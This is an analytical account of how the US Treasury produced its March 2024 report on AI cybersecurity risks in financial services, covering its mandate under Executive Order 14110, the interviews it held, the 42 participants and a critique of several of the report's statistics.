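# How the US Treasury Made Its March 2024 Report on AI Cybersecurity Risks in Finance

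## The order, the office and the official behind the report

The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) covers how banks, insurers and other financial firms use artificial intelligence (AI) against hackers and fraudsters, how hackers and fraudsters use it against them, and what new weaknesses AI creates in the firms' own systems. President Biden ordered the report, and the Treasury released it on 27 March 2024. It is 51 pages long, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Most of its evidence comes from 42 interviews in late 2023. The report starts with firms' current uses of AI, then covers threats and existing regulation, and ends with recommended practices and ten problems for further work.

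The report has no legal force. The Treasury stated in its press release, *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report on Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity* (2024), that the report "does not impose any requirements" and takes no position for or against AI in finance.

The Treasury took its definition of AI from the president's order, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. This includes the fraud-detection software that many banks had run for more than a decade. It also includes generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or other content modelled on its training data, and which accounts for much of the public interest in AI.

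### A one-sentence mandate

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal departments on AI, on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages and sets out the Treasury's task in one sentence, section 4.3(a)(ii). That sentence, which also appears in the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), gave the Secretary of the Treasury 150 days to report publicly on "best practices for financial institutions to manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks". The deadline was 28 March 2024, and the Treasury published its report the day before.

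The Treasury itself decided to rely on interviews. Biden did not specify a method, such as running a survey, calling for public comments or testing systems. The closest he came was a general instruction in section 2 of the order, where he told all agencies to take into account, "as feasible", the views of other agencies, industry, academics, civil society, labour unions and foreign allies.

The tasks before and after that sentence help show what sort of document Biden had ordered. Section 4.3(a)(i) gave every department responsible for a critical industry 90 days to send the Secretary of Homeland Security an assessment of how AI might expose that industry to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. Each department had to repeat the assessment at least once a year. The Treasury had to submit one too, but the order did not require anyone to publish it. Section 4.3(a)(iii) gave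 the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to incorporate the NIST AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Officials were then to take steps towards making suitable parts of those guidelines compulsory.

The framework is voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, released in January 2023. It divides AI risk management into four activities: govern (decide who answers for the risk), map (work out where it arises), measure (assess it) and manage (act on it). Many of the bankers who spoke to the Treasury compared their own practices with it.

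The public report on finance, the only item in section 4.3(a) about a single industry, had no such path towards regulation. Biden attached no follow-up to it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

### What the mandate left out

Six days before Biden signed the order, Graham Steele, then the Treasury's Assistant Secretary for Financial Institutions, gave a speech on AI at a conference for public officials organised by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. He mentioned that the administration was developing an executive order. The speech is a useful record of the Treasury's thinking at the time, because Steele was responsible for its policy views on banks, credit unions, insurance, consumer protection and financial cybersecurity.

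Steele (2023), in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary for Financial Institutions Graham Steele*, sorted the risks of AI into three categories:

- **Design.** Some models are so opaque that nobody can explain their output, which may hide biased or inaccurate results and put a lender in breach of fair-lending law.
- **Human use.** Firms may lean too heavily on a faulty model. Steele's examples were the financial crisis of 2007–09 and the failure of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund.
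- **Operations and cybersecurity.** AI consumes large volumes of varied data, so firms need controls on the quality, security and privacy of that data. Steele wanted the big cloud companies to take the lead in building them.

The rest of Steele's remarks on particular uses of AI were mostly about discrimination and privacy. On consumer lending, Steele worried that models could learn past prejudices from historical data, and that lenders' demand for new kinds of data could lead to commercial surveillance. On insurance, Steele cited a survey by state commissioners in which 88 percent of private car insurers said they used, planned to use or planned to explore AI or machine learning. Steele warned that a biased model could lead to unfairly high premiums for a racial group.

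Biden asked the Treasury to report on only the cybersecurity half of Steele's last category. The White House was aware of the other risks, since section 2 of the order lists financial services among the fields where mistakes by AI, or misuse of it, could be costly for consumers. But the assignment did not include those concerns, and the Treasury explicitly excluded them from the report, along with investor protection, financial stability and questions of financial regulation.

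The Treasury widened the mandate to include fraud. Its officials argued that banks' experience with using AI to catch fraud holds lessons for cybersecurity, and that the two jobs increasingly overlap because more fraudsters now exploit gaps in cybersecurity. Both reasons seem fair. The addition mattered a good deal, because it would otherwise have been hard to fit in two of the best-known problems the report describes, the shortage of shared fraud data and the disadvantage of small banks in building fraud models.

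### An office that works with banks but does not supervise them

The job of writing the report went to the Treasury's Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection (OCCIP) because the Treasury is the Sector Risk Management Agency for finance. Each critical industry has such an agency, a federal department that works with it on security. The Treasury already had this role under an earlier presidential directive, when it was called the "sector-specific agency" for finance, according to a review of its work by the department's inspector general (Treasury OIG).

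The U.S. Treasury's *Roles and Responsibilities of the Sector Risk Management Agency* (2024) lists six duties for the Treasury: helping the industry manage its risks, assessing those risks, coordinating between firms and government, sharing information about threats, supporting firms during incidents and helping them prepare for emergencies. Within the Treasury, OCCIP leads this work. In October 2024 it had about 30 full-time staff in four teams, under a Deputy Assistant Secretary. That official reports to the Assistant Secretary for Financial Institutions, who was Steele at the time of the speech.

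None of these duties involves inspecting or punishing banks. At the federal level that work belongs mainly to the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the National Credit Union Administration and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, as the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Services Sector Risk Management Plan* (2025) explains, while state agencies regulate state-chartered institutions. (The Comptroller's office is also a bureau of the Treasury, but it is separate from OCCIP.) OCCIP can recommend security measures to firms. Bankers who spoke with its staff were therefore talking to a partner rather than an examiner, which probably made the conversations franker. But the office also lacked an examiner's access to banks' systems to check what bankers told it.

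Because its staff is so small and it has no supervisory powers, OCCIP depends on two standing bodies. Regulators coordinate on security through the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC), which the Treasury chairs and which had 18 federal and state member organisations in early 2023. Its industry counterpart is the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), a non-profit body dating from 2002 and made up of trade associations, financial utilities and the most critical firms. The FSSCC provides expertise and, by the Treasury's own description, also presses for government policies that fit the sector's needs.

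### The cloud report as a model

The Treasury had used much the same approach a year earlier. In February 2023 it published *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services*, a study of financial firms' move from their own data centres to computers rented from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. The Treasury's leadership commissioned the study, without a presidential order, as part of the FBIIC's continuing review of cybersecurity.

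The report's evidence came from regulators and the industry. A working group of ten FBIIC members contributed their knowledge of the law and what they had observed at the firms they oversee. The Treasury and some of those agencies also held roundtables with trade associations, cloud companies and think tanks, and talked separately with individual organisations. An annex lists 48 participants, from JP Morgan Chase and Amazon Web Services down to Santa Cruz County Bank, but everyone spoke without attribution, so readers cannot tell who held which view.

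The U.S. Treasury acknowledged a limit to this approach. One of the main worries about the cloud is that too many banks depend on too few providers. Interviews could establish that firms were worried, but officials could not fully assess how serious the problem was because the industry had no common way of measuring its critical uses of cloud services.

It is harder to say who led the work, because the Treasury credits no office or official in its account of how it made the cloud report. The announcement, *New Treasury Report Assesses Opportunities, Challenges Facing Financial Sector Cloud-Based Technology Adoption* (2023), quotes Deputy Secretary Wally Adeyemo. The best clue comes from MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, which reported that Todd Conklin, OCCIP's Deputy Assistant Secretary, went through the findings at an Atlantic Council event on 17 July 2023. This suggests that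 OCCIP had a large part in the report but does not prove that it was in charge.

The work that followed the cloud report probably shaped the AI report more than the cloud report's text did. In February the Treasury had promised a steering group of government agencies, but the Cloud Executive Steering Group (CESG) that it launched on 25 May also included industry. According to the U.S. Treasury's *U.S. Department of the Treasury Kicks Off Public-Private Executive Steering Group* (2023), the group had five co-chairs. Three were officials: Steele, Acting Comptroller of the Currency Michael Hsu and Rohit Chopra, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The other two were Bill Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, and Ron Green, chair of the FSSCC and chief security officer of Mastercard. The FSSCC led three of the group's six objectives, including the guidance on good practice,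 and public agencies led the other three.

So when Biden's order arrived five months later, the Treasury already had a group of senior bankers and security chiefs to call on. The CESG's private members and several FSSCC committees helped it meet firms for the AI report. In the U.S. Treasury press release, Under Secretary for Domestic Finance Nellie Liang said the report "builds on our successful public-private partnership for secure cloud adoption".

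Both reports also carry a disclaimer that they impose nothing and endorse nothing, include a section on "gaps in human capital", and return often to the difficulties of small institutions. But regulators formed a working group that helped develop the cloud report, while the U.S. Treasury describes no such group in its account of the AI report's method. The Treasury singled out help from industry, and the press release lists regulatory agencies among "additional stakeholders", next to technology companies and trade associations.

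### Todd Conklin

Conklin headed OCCIP during the interviews. His background is in investigation, intelligence and sanctions, and later in data. Before joining the Treasury, he was an investigator at the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime as well as protecting presidents, and an intelligence officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and maps. ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal officials, reported both posts.

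Sources disagree about when Conklin moved to the Treasury. According to a conference biography, the ASU+GSV Summit's *Todd Conklin*, he joined the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the Treasury's sanctions office, in 2007. According to ExecutiveGov, he joined the Treasury in September 2010, first as liaison to an Afghan counter-narcotics police unit. The biography also lists him in that post from 2010 to 2011, so the accounts differ only on the three years before it. At the start of 2024, ExecutiveGov credited him with "over 16 years" in government, which would put his first federal job at about 2007. One account may have mistaken the start of his government career for the start of his Treasury career, but the published sources do not settle the question.

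From 2011 to 2013 Conklin was the sanctions office's attaché to Mexico and Central America, and he later became deputy associate director of the unit that selects targets for sanctions. He then became chief data officer of the Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence, the Treasury's arm for sanctions and illicit finance. In that job and as chief information officer for its intelligence platforms, he worked on a secure cloud system and a central store for sanctions and money-laundering data. So before the AI report, he had already run the sort of data project that many of the interviewed firms were attempting.

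He was in charge of OCCIP by July 2023. In January 2024 he announced on LinkedIn that he was becoming the Treasury's Chief AI Officer and Deputy Assistant Secretary for cyber. MeriTalk's report on the appointment gave his earlier title as deputy assistant secretary for "cyber threat intelligence", though the site had used a different title, at OCCIP, the summer before. ExecutiveGov implied that he had left OCCIP for the new job, but the conference biography lists both roles together, along with that of counsellor to the Deputy Secretary. He most likely added the AI post to the one he had. He had overseen the interviews as the Treasury's head of financial-sector cybersecurity, since they were over before he became its AI chief.

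The public record of Conklin's personal part in the report is thin. In its press release, the Treasury credited OCCIP with leading the work and quoted Liang, but did not name Conklin. The report's title page carries only the department's name. One annex lists the outside participants, but none lists the officials who questioned them or wrote the text. On a podcast episode, Cyber Focus' *Treasury’s Cyber Defenses and AI Future with Todd Conklin* (2024), Conklin spoke of the work as a shared product, calling it "the body of work that we published on cloud and AI". He can safely be called the official responsible for the office that produced the report, but whether he conducted interviews, drafted sections or chose the recommendations is undocumented.

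He spoke more openly about the approach. He told the podcast's host, Frank Cilluffo, that the "Treasury model" is to make sure the financial sector can "help us curate what those priorities should be".

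## How the interviews were done and who was heard

To collect evidence, staff in Conklin's office interviewed banks, technology companies, trade associations and others. They also attended a series of meetings on AI held by an industry committee, which turned the discussions into a paper dated February 2024. The Treasury describes this work in about a page of its report. Two annexes contain the committee's paper and the names of the participating organisations, and a few participants have since written about their part.

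### The interviews

The U.S. Treasury said only that it held its 42 "in-depth discussions" in "late 2023". Most of them probably took place after Biden signed the order on 30 October, though Steele knew the order was coming and his colleagues may have started early. If all 42 fell between the signing and the end of December, the office held nearly five a week, a fast pace for a team of about 30 people with other duties. The office then had about twelve weeks to finish the report.

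The Treasury did not explain how the CESG's private members and the FSSCC committees helped it arrange the interviews. They may have passed on contact details or suggested which firms to invite. It is also unclear who all the helpers were, because the Treasury named only two private members, the co-chairs from PNC and Mastercard, when it launched the CESG. Both companies appear on the list of participants.

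The interviews covered three topics:

- how financial firms were using AI for cybersecurity and against fraud
- what participants thought of the risks that AI poses
- which practices they considered best for managing those risks.

Biden had asked only for the best practices, but they would have been hard to understand without the other two topics. The Treasury had also used a very similar agenda for its cloud report, asking about the state of cloud adoption, views on its risks, and how firms managed the risks of relying on suppliers. It did not state in the AI report that participants again spoke without attribution, but it seems to have kept the practice. For example, it mentioned that one firm has about 400 employees working on AI systems to prevent fraud, but did not name the firm.

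Anonymity makes it easier for a bank to describe gaps in its defences, because hackers, customers and competitors can't read the description under its name. But nobody outside the Treasury can then check a statement with the firm that made it, or judge whether the firm had a motive for making it.

### The industry committee's meetings

The FSSCC's Research and Development Committee held its own discussions in the autumn of 2023 on how advances in AI, including tools such as ChatGPT, could affect cybersecurity, fraud prevention, supplier management and firms' internal governance. The committee wrote that it organised the discussions to inform the Treasury's report.

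According to Carlson (2024), the American Bankers Association (ABA), a trade association for US banks, set up the meetings on the committee's behalf, and financial experts, Treasury staff and other government officials took part. John Carlson is the ABA's senior vice-president for cybersecurity regulation and resilience, and his article, *Treasury*, appeared in the association's own journal. The Treasury attended at the committee's invitation, so the industry set the agenda for these meetings.

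The committee then wrote a six-page paper for policymakers on uses of AI, the risks and possible responses. The Treasury took the paper into account and reprinted it as an annex to its report. According to the Treasury, the FSSCC published the paper in February 2024, but the ABA Banking Journal reported that it was released as part of the Treasury's report in late March.

The paper is not an independent check on the interviews, because the committee is one of the 42 participants the Treasury listed. The ABA is another, and Carlson confirmed that the Treasury interviewed ABA staff. A large bank could have given the Treasury its views in its own interview, through a trade association, and at the committee's meetings. So when the paper and the interviews agree, as they do on banks comparing their practices with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the same people may have made the same point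 twice. Neither the committee nor the Treasury published how many meetings were held or who attended.

### The 42 names

The Treasury listed the participants alphabetically in Annex B. The table here groups them by main business. A few could go in a different group. IBM, for instance, also does consulting, and Moody's is best known for its credit ratings.

| Kind of organisation | Number | Names |
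|---|---|---|
| Large banks and other large financial institutions | 11 | Ally Financial, Bank of America, Capital One, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, PNC, TIAA, Truist, U.S. Bank, Wells Fargo |
| Small banks and credit unions | 5 | Chesapeake Bank, Lewis & Clark Bank, Northwest Preferred Federal Credit Union, Optus Bank, Passumpsic Bank |
| Payments and clearing | 2 | Mastercard, Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC) |
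| Industry bodies | 6 | American Bankers Association, Bank Policy Institute, Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), FSSCC Research and Development Committee, Institute of International Finance, Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association |
| Technology companies | 6 | Amazon Web Services, DXC Technology, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| Core providers (suppliers of banks' software for deposits, loans and payments) | 2 | FIS, Fiserv |
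| Security, data and anti-fraud firms | 5 | Bitsight, Darktrace Federal, Moody's, Quantexa, Trail of Bits |
| Consultancies | 2 | Accenture, Oliver Wyman |
| Research group | 1 | FinRegLab |
| Government bodies | 2 | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |

Financial firms make up 18 of the 42. Another 15 sell technology, data or advice, much of it to banks. These sellers could tell the Treasury what many clients were asking for, but they also stood to gain if officials took a favourable view of AI.

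The two government bodies had specific reasons to take part. NIST wrote the risk framework that many of the banks were using. FinCEN, which receives banks' reports of suspicious activity, holds the kind of data on past fraud that small banks lack. FinCEN is also a bureau of the Treasury, so the annex title "External Participants" is not quite accurate.

Small lenders are thinly represented on the list. The Treasury accurately described its financial participants as being of all sizes, but only five local institutions stood in for most of a sector that contains thousands of firms. For the cloud report, it had heard from two credit unions and several local banks. Of the 18 organisations on both lists, only one, Lewis & Clark, is a small lender. This matters because much of the Treasury's report concerns the difficulties of small institutions. Conklin seems to have been aware of the shortage.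 At an ABA conference in June 2024, he urged bankers to respond to a new public consultation and said the Treasury needed to hear from "especially our smallest institutions".

### Conflicting counts

Published figures for the size of the exercise differ slightly. The Treasury counted 42 interviews in its report, while its press release, *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report* (2024), refers to interviews with 42 "companies". *Treasury Department AI chief encourages bank feedback on the technology* (2024), the ABA Banking Journal's account of Conklin's conference talk, puts the number at "roughly 50 financial sector participants".

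The simplest explanation for the first two figures is that each name in Annex B stands for one interview. The Treasury never stated this, and some organisations may have had two interviews while others shared one. "Companies" is also a loose description of the list, which includes six industry bodies, two government agencies and a research group.

The figure of 50 is less reliable because it comes from a journalist's paraphrase of a talk given months later. Conklin may have rounded up or been thinking of the 48 participants in the cloud report. Or he may have counted people the Treasury met outside the 42 interviews, since the Treasury wrote that its outreach "included" the 42. It seems best to use 42 for the interviews and treat the total number of contacts as unknown.

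None of these figures shows how many separate points of view the Treasury heard. IBM wrote that its cloud team engaged with the Treasury so that officials would hear the concerns of its Financial Services Cloud Council, a group of IBM's financial clients, so that one name on the list stands for an unknown number of firms. The same is true of the trade associations, on a larger scale, and some of the firms they represent were also interviewed separately. The number of independent sources could be well above 42 or somewhat below it.

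### What the Treasury did not publish, and who is absent

The Treasury published the names of the organisations but very little else about the interviews. It did not release:

- the questions
- the rule it used to choose participants
- notes or transcripts
- the names or job titles of the people it spoke to
- whether any organisation declined to take part.

The missing job titles may matter, because a bank's head of security and its head of government relations could give quite different accounts of the same AI system.

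Consumer groups are the most significant absence. Biden had told agencies to consider the views of civil society, academics and labour unions where feasible, and FinRegLab is the closest match on the list. Consumer groups were relevant even if consumer protection lay outside the report, because the Treasury had chosen to include fraud, and customers lose money to fraudsters or lose access to their accounts when a bank's software wrongly suspects them. The Treasury recorded a warning from the financial industry that the data used to train fraud models might over-represent some demographic groups, but set it aside as out of scope. It mentioned consumer advocates only as people to include in later conversations about core providers.

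The list includes Google and Microsoft, which were building large generative models or selling access to them, but not specialist developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI is missing even though the FSSCC committee had singled out ChatGPT when it explained the purpose of its meetings. Microsoft could describe how banks used OpenAI's models through its cloud, but it was less able to explain how OpenAI had trained them, and the banks told the Treasury they had significant concerns about how models were trained.

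The insurance industry is also nearly absent. TIAA, which provides pensions and annuities, is the only insurer on the list, and no home or car insurer appears. The Treasury could easily have found more insurers, since AIG and Prudential had contributed to the cloud report.

Bank supervisors such as the Federal Reserve do not appear in Annex B either, but agencies in the FBIIC, the regulators' committee on security, advised the Treasury on topics for the chapter on regulation. This may be why the Treasury counted "regulatory agencies" among its stakeholders in the press release.

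### Did the industry choose its own witnesses?

The obvious objection to this method is that the Treasury let the industry help choose who would speak for it. Annex B includes an FSSCC committee and the companies of the steering group's two private co-chairs. Firms with weak controls or an embarrassing failure in their past were presumably less likely to volunteer or be recommended.

Comparing the 42 names with the FSSCC's membership gives a rough test of how far the council's influence went. Seventeen of them also appear on a list of council members in *Financial Services Sector*, a web page of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The page is undated and still includes Credit Suisse, which UBS took over in 2023, so it only approximates the membership that autumn. The list includes 10 of the 11 large financial institutions, Mastercard, DTCC and every industry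 body except the committee, which is part of the council. It includes none of the five small lenders and none of the technology, security or consulting firms.

The Treasury looked beyond the council, as 24 of the 42 names are neither members nor part of it. But almost all of what it heard about large banks came from firms inside the council, which also presses the government for policies that suit the sector. The overlap does not prove that the council picked these firms, because the largest American banks belong to it anyway and any sensible list would have included several of them.

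A better defence of the method is that it suited the task. Biden wanted best practices, so it made sense to talk to the people most likely to have them. A random sample of banks would have better shown how common a practice was, but many of those banks would have had little to teach. The industry's help was also practical, because a small office had to find dozens of willing organisations within a few weeks, and security chiefs are more likely to talk candidly after an introduction from someone they trust.

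The participants' interests also conflicted, which made the Treasury less likely to hear a single agreed account. Banks complained that vendors' descriptions of AI products did not match the banks' understanding of how those products worked. Some small institutions said they had trouble getting their own data from their core providers. The Treasury published both complaints, although vendors and two core providers were among the participants.

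The U.S. Treasury also cautioned that its observations reflect participants' "perception of the state of AI" and are not "an authoritative assessment of actual AI usage". This caveat fairly describes what such interviews can provide, and it answers much of the objection for readers who keep it in mind, but it is easy to lose. The Treasury wrote in the report that there "appears to be" a widening gap in capability between the largest and smallest institutions, but in its press release it wrote that there "is" one.

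The selection of participants therefore matters more for some statements than for others. A bank's description of how it keeps an inventory of its data is useful to other banks no matter who arranged the meeting. Statements about regulation deserve much more suspicion. The Treasury reported that every participant thought the existing rules allowed for "prudent innovation". But most of the participants were regulated firms, their trade associations or their suppliers, and they were talking to a department that works closely with their regulators, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rules are good. The Treasury did not interview any consumer groups, which might well have disagreed.

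A fully open process would probably have taken too long. When the U.S. Treasury (2024) later asked the public for written comments on AI in finance, it received more than 100 letters, some of them from consumer advocates, but FedScoop reported that its findings took six months to appear, longer than the 150 days Biden had allowed for the March report. Even so, the Treasury could have included two or three consumer groups in the interviews it was already holding and published its rule for choosing participants without identifying who said what.

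## How the interviews became findings, March 2024

The Treasury published no account of how it turned its interview notes into a report. A biography from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, credits Peretti, the Treasury's Deputy Chief AI Officer, with overseeing the report's publication. He may or may not have helped to write it. The best evidence of how the interviews were used is the report's wording, because its authors usually indicated whose view they were giving.

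### Kinds of statement

The U.S. Treasury mixed five kinds of statement, often within a page or two of each other.

| Where the statement came from | Usual wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewees | "reported", "stated", "noted" | Most firms were proceeding with caution on generative AI |
| Regulators in the FBIIC | "advised", "have noted" | Firms must obey fair-lending law however they use AI |
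| Published sources | a footnote | Fraudsters used a fake voice to take nearly $250,000 from a British subsidiary |
| The Treasury's advice | "should consider" | Banks should consider asking vendors to tell them when the AI in a product changes |
| The Treasury's promises | "Treasury will" | The Chief AI Officer will assemble a team from across the department to work on AI and fraud |

The Treasury did not count how many interviewees held each view. It wrote that "a few", "several", "many" or "most" did, referring sometimes to all participants, sometimes to financial institutions and sometimes only to "major" financial institutions. "Most" of the 18 financial firms could mean ten. These words help readers distinguish a concern peculiar to one firm from a shared one, but they are very little evidence of how common a practice is among thousands of American lenders.

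It is hard to tell which material came from the regulators. The chapter on regulation summarises existing rules, such as those on testing models and supervising suppliers. Near the end, the Treasury wrote that FBIIC agencies "also advised of" two topics outside cybersecurity: consumer and investor protection, and a proposed rule on conflicts of interest at brokers and investment advisers. The "also" suggests that the agencies had supplied some of the earlier material, but the Treasury did not say which.

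The report also doesn't clearly separate what firms do from what the Treasury thinks they should do. The Treasury introduced its chapter on best practices as a description of what participants had shared. Parts of the chapter are that, such as the passage on banks that keep an inventory of where their data comes from. Other parts, including the list of questions for vendors, are advice not attributed to any interviewee.

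Readers took at least one of the report's descriptions as advice. The Treasury wrote that some firms had put a single official in charge of AI risk, while others had set up a centre of expertise or left the job to the board, but it did not favour any of these arrangements. Yet in June, according to the ABA Banking Journal, Conklin told bankers that the report emphasised having one person or party able to drive AI topics across a bank.

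The advice was not compulsory, but it could still influence firms. In *Treasury's Report on AI (Part 1)* (2024), the law firm Debevoise, which had recently hosted Conklin to discuss the report, told financial institutions to prepare for further regulation by adopting the practices in it.

### Five claims and their basis

According to the report's executive summary, one large firm cut fraud by an estimated 50 percent with AI models trained only on its own past data. The figure appears nowhere else in the report, and the later chapters contain nothing more precise than a statement from some of the world's largest banks that they had "significantly" reduced fraud. The Treasury did not explain what the firm had measured (attempted frauds, successful ones or money lost), over what period, or what else the firm had changed during that time.

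The Treasury then argued that fraudsters blocked by such models would probably turn to smaller institutions. It cited no evidence, though the claim seems plausible. If it is true, the 50 percent figure overstates the benefit to the sector as a whole, because some of the fraud moved to other institutions.

The firm with about 400 employees working on AI against fraud is also anonymous. A firm can count its staff more easily than it can estimate prevented fraud, so the figure is probably about right. But "working on" could cover anything from building models to reviewing the alerts they produce. Some of the largest banks told the Treasury that they employ hundreds of AI developers, which makes 400 believable. This doesn't confirm the figure, because the same bank may have supplied both statements.

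The claim that "every participant" thought current rules allow prudent innovation can hardly be literally true. The participants included two government bodies, NIST and FinCEN, a chipmaker, NVIDIA, and a security consultancy, Trail of Bits. The Treasury may have meant every financial firm, or everyone who addressed the subject. In its chapter on regulation, it wrote more cautiously that firms "mostly" noted clear expectations from regulators. Carlson, summarising the report for bankers, left out the claim of unanimity and wrote only that financial institutions understand what US regulators expect and can talk to them productively.

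The other two claims concern synthetic identities, which fraudsters create by combining real and invented personal details. In its introduction, the Treasury wrote that this kind of fraud "costs financial institutions more than $6 billion per year". Two chapters later it quoted the source, in which $6 billion is one consultancy's estimate of what US lenders lost in 2016. The introduction presented this old estimate for a single year as a current annual cost and added "more than".

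Both footnotes date the source, the Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System*, to July 2023. It was published in 2020, and the web address in the footnotes ends in "july-2020". Federal Reserve staff had warned that the losses are difficult to quantify because definitions and detection methods differ. The Federal Reserve has since cited an estimate of $20 billion for 2020, so the Treasury's figure may well have been too low. Some of the difference could come from definitions, though, and neither figure is much evidence about AI.

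The last claim, that 87 percent of surveyed lenders had given credit to synthetic customers, comes from Deduce's *Financial Jeopardy* (2023). Deduce, which sells anti-fraud products, paid Wakefield Research to carry out the survey. Wakefield questioned 500 fraud and risk managers online in September 2023, all at financial or financial-technology companies that extend credit other than mortgages.

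The Treasury disclosed that Deduce had commissioned the survey, but not that Deduce sells fraud protection. It also described the 87 percent as a share of companies, although Wakefield had questioned individuals, some of whom may have worked at the same company. It is also a little odd that only 76 percent of respondents believed their organisation had approved accounts for synthetic customers, since lending to someone usually requires approving an account. Perhaps some respondents counted offers of credit that nobody took up.

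The Treasury also repeated the survey's finding that synthetic fraud had risen by 17 percent in two years. The figure is an average of the managers' own estimates, and all 500 reported a rise. The Treasury added that the researchers could not link the increase to AI. It did not mention that 76 percent of the same managers thought the industry was prepared for synthetic fraud created with AI.

Deduce was not among the 42 participants, but IBM was, and the Treasury took statistics from both. It cited IBM for the average cost of a data breach in 2023, $4.45 million, and for the finding that firms using AI and automation to detect risks had lower costs. IBM sells such tools, and the firms that buy them may be better protected in other ways too.

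### How the method led to the main themes

Treasury identified the gap between large and small banks by raising the same topics with very different firms. Large banks described building their own AI systems. Small lenders said they lacked the staff and expertise to do so and relied on core providers and other vendors. AI suppliers said larger firms had approached them with thousands of possible uses. The accounts of all three groups support this finding, which gives it better support than most in the report, even though only five small lenders were on the list.

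It is much less clear that the gap was growing, because interviews from a single season can show that a gap exists but can't show how it is changing unless the interviewers ask about the past. The U.S. Treasury did offer a reason to expect growth, which is that firms already using cloud computing can start experimenting with AI sooner and have longer to refine it. Several interviewees feared that small institutions would merge into larger ones.

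A fraud-detection model learns from past cases, so its accuracy depends on how many there are, how varied they are and how well the bank recorded them. A bank with millions of customers has much more past fraud to train on than a village credit union. Sharing fraud data would help. Financial firms had shared information about cyberthreats since 1999 through FS-ISAC, an industry body, but they had no comparable clearinghouse for fraud.

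The interviews probably influenced the proposed solutions as much as the diagnosis. The Treasury pointed to efforts by the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, and to possible help from FS-ISAC, FinCEN and the core providers. All of them, or companies of their kind, were on the list of participants. The diagnosis could still be right, since the Federal Reserve had talked to more than 50 industry experts for its 2020 paper and also concluded that sharing matters most to small institutions. The Federal Reserve gave more reasons why banks hold back. They are unsure which information the law protects them for sharing, and they worry about their reputations and about losing an advantage over competitors. The Treasury discussed only the risk to customers' privacy, so its report explained little about why fraud data was scarce.

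One of the three themes was that "AI" has no agreed meaning. The interviews support this theme best, because the disagreement among the interviewees is itself the evidence. One firm preferred "augmented intelligence", to stress that people still make the decisions. Another said "prompt" and "response" instead of "question" and "answer", to avoid making software sound human. The Treasury similarly objected to "hallucination", the usual word for false output from generative AI, because it suggests that a system means something by its output.

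This finding weakens some of the others. If firms disagree about what counts as AI, a bank that reports 400 AI staff might have only 150 by another bank's definition, and two banks that both "use AI against fraud" could be running quite different software. The Treasury added a glossary as a first step towards a common vocabulary. It defines "firewall" and "prompt" but not artificial intelligence, which the Treasury had defined in the report's introduction.

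The interviews added less to the chapter on threats. Only a few of the financial institutions had begun to study attacks on AI systems themselves, such as corrupting the data a model learns from. Most institutions said successful attacks so far had mainly involved deceiving people and faking identities. The Treasury turned to published accounts for examples, including the case of an employee in Hong Kong who paid out $25 million after a scammer posed as the company's finance chief. Debevoise's *Treasury's Report on AI (Part 2)* (2024) says, fairly, that the discussion of threats "did not break new ground" but was a helpful inventory.

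### "Nutrition labels" and the Treasury's own example

The report's proposal for a standard label on generative AI, similar to the nutrition label on food, came from the banks. They told the U.S. Treasury that they had privacy and liability concerns about the data behind commercial models, and that such a label would help. A vendor would state what data it had used to train a model, where the data came from, and what would happen to any data a customer entered. In the glossary, the Treasury suggested that a label could also include scores for data quality, personal information and toxicity.

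The Treasury compared the label to a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software. It promised only to work with other agencies on whether to explore the idea further. It had interviewed several of the companies that would have to fill in such labels, but did not report their views on the idea.

The Treasury offered itself as a model for a related problem, managing a firm's own data. It described how its Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence had created the post of chief data officer. The officer set up a board of executives to govern data and led a project that produced a shared data platform, CACHE, in 2023. Conklin once held that post, but the Treasury did not name the officer, and Conklin's public biographies do not date his time in the job. *US Treasury Focuses on AI Challenges and Opportunities with Todd Conklin* (2024), TRM Labs' podcast interview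 with him on the day of the report's release, came with a biography that omits the post. It is therefore unclear whether his office was praising his own work. In either case, the Treasury was judging its own project, and it gave no outside assessment of the results.

### The industry's paper and the question of regulation

The FSSCC committee's annexed paper covers many of the same topics in a more promotional tone. The committee wrote that firms using AI to detect fraud had seen "transformative results", but gave no figures. It was more specific about the drawbacks. Many institutions rely on a person to check AI output, and the committee worried that reviewers vary in experience and may come to trust the output too much. It also reported that only a few larger institutions had used generative AI for their own cybersecurity, and in limited ways.

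The committee argued that uncertainty about the rules can delay new technology even when a firm has effective controls. It therefore asked regulators to set the outcomes they want, focus on whether a firm manages its risks well overall, and let the firm choose its methods. It also warned against "overly restrictive oversight". This seems to conflict with the claim that every participant was content with the current rules, since the committee was a participant. Both can be true if firms were happy with existing rules but nervous about future ones, which is how Carlson described their position.

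The U.S. Treasury did not take up these requests. It wrote that it would not "weigh in on whether there are regulatory gaps", but offered to work with the FBIIC and the FSSCC to map existing and expected rules. It was more receptive to the committee's idea of adapting the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to finance, and its ten next steps include a similar proposal.

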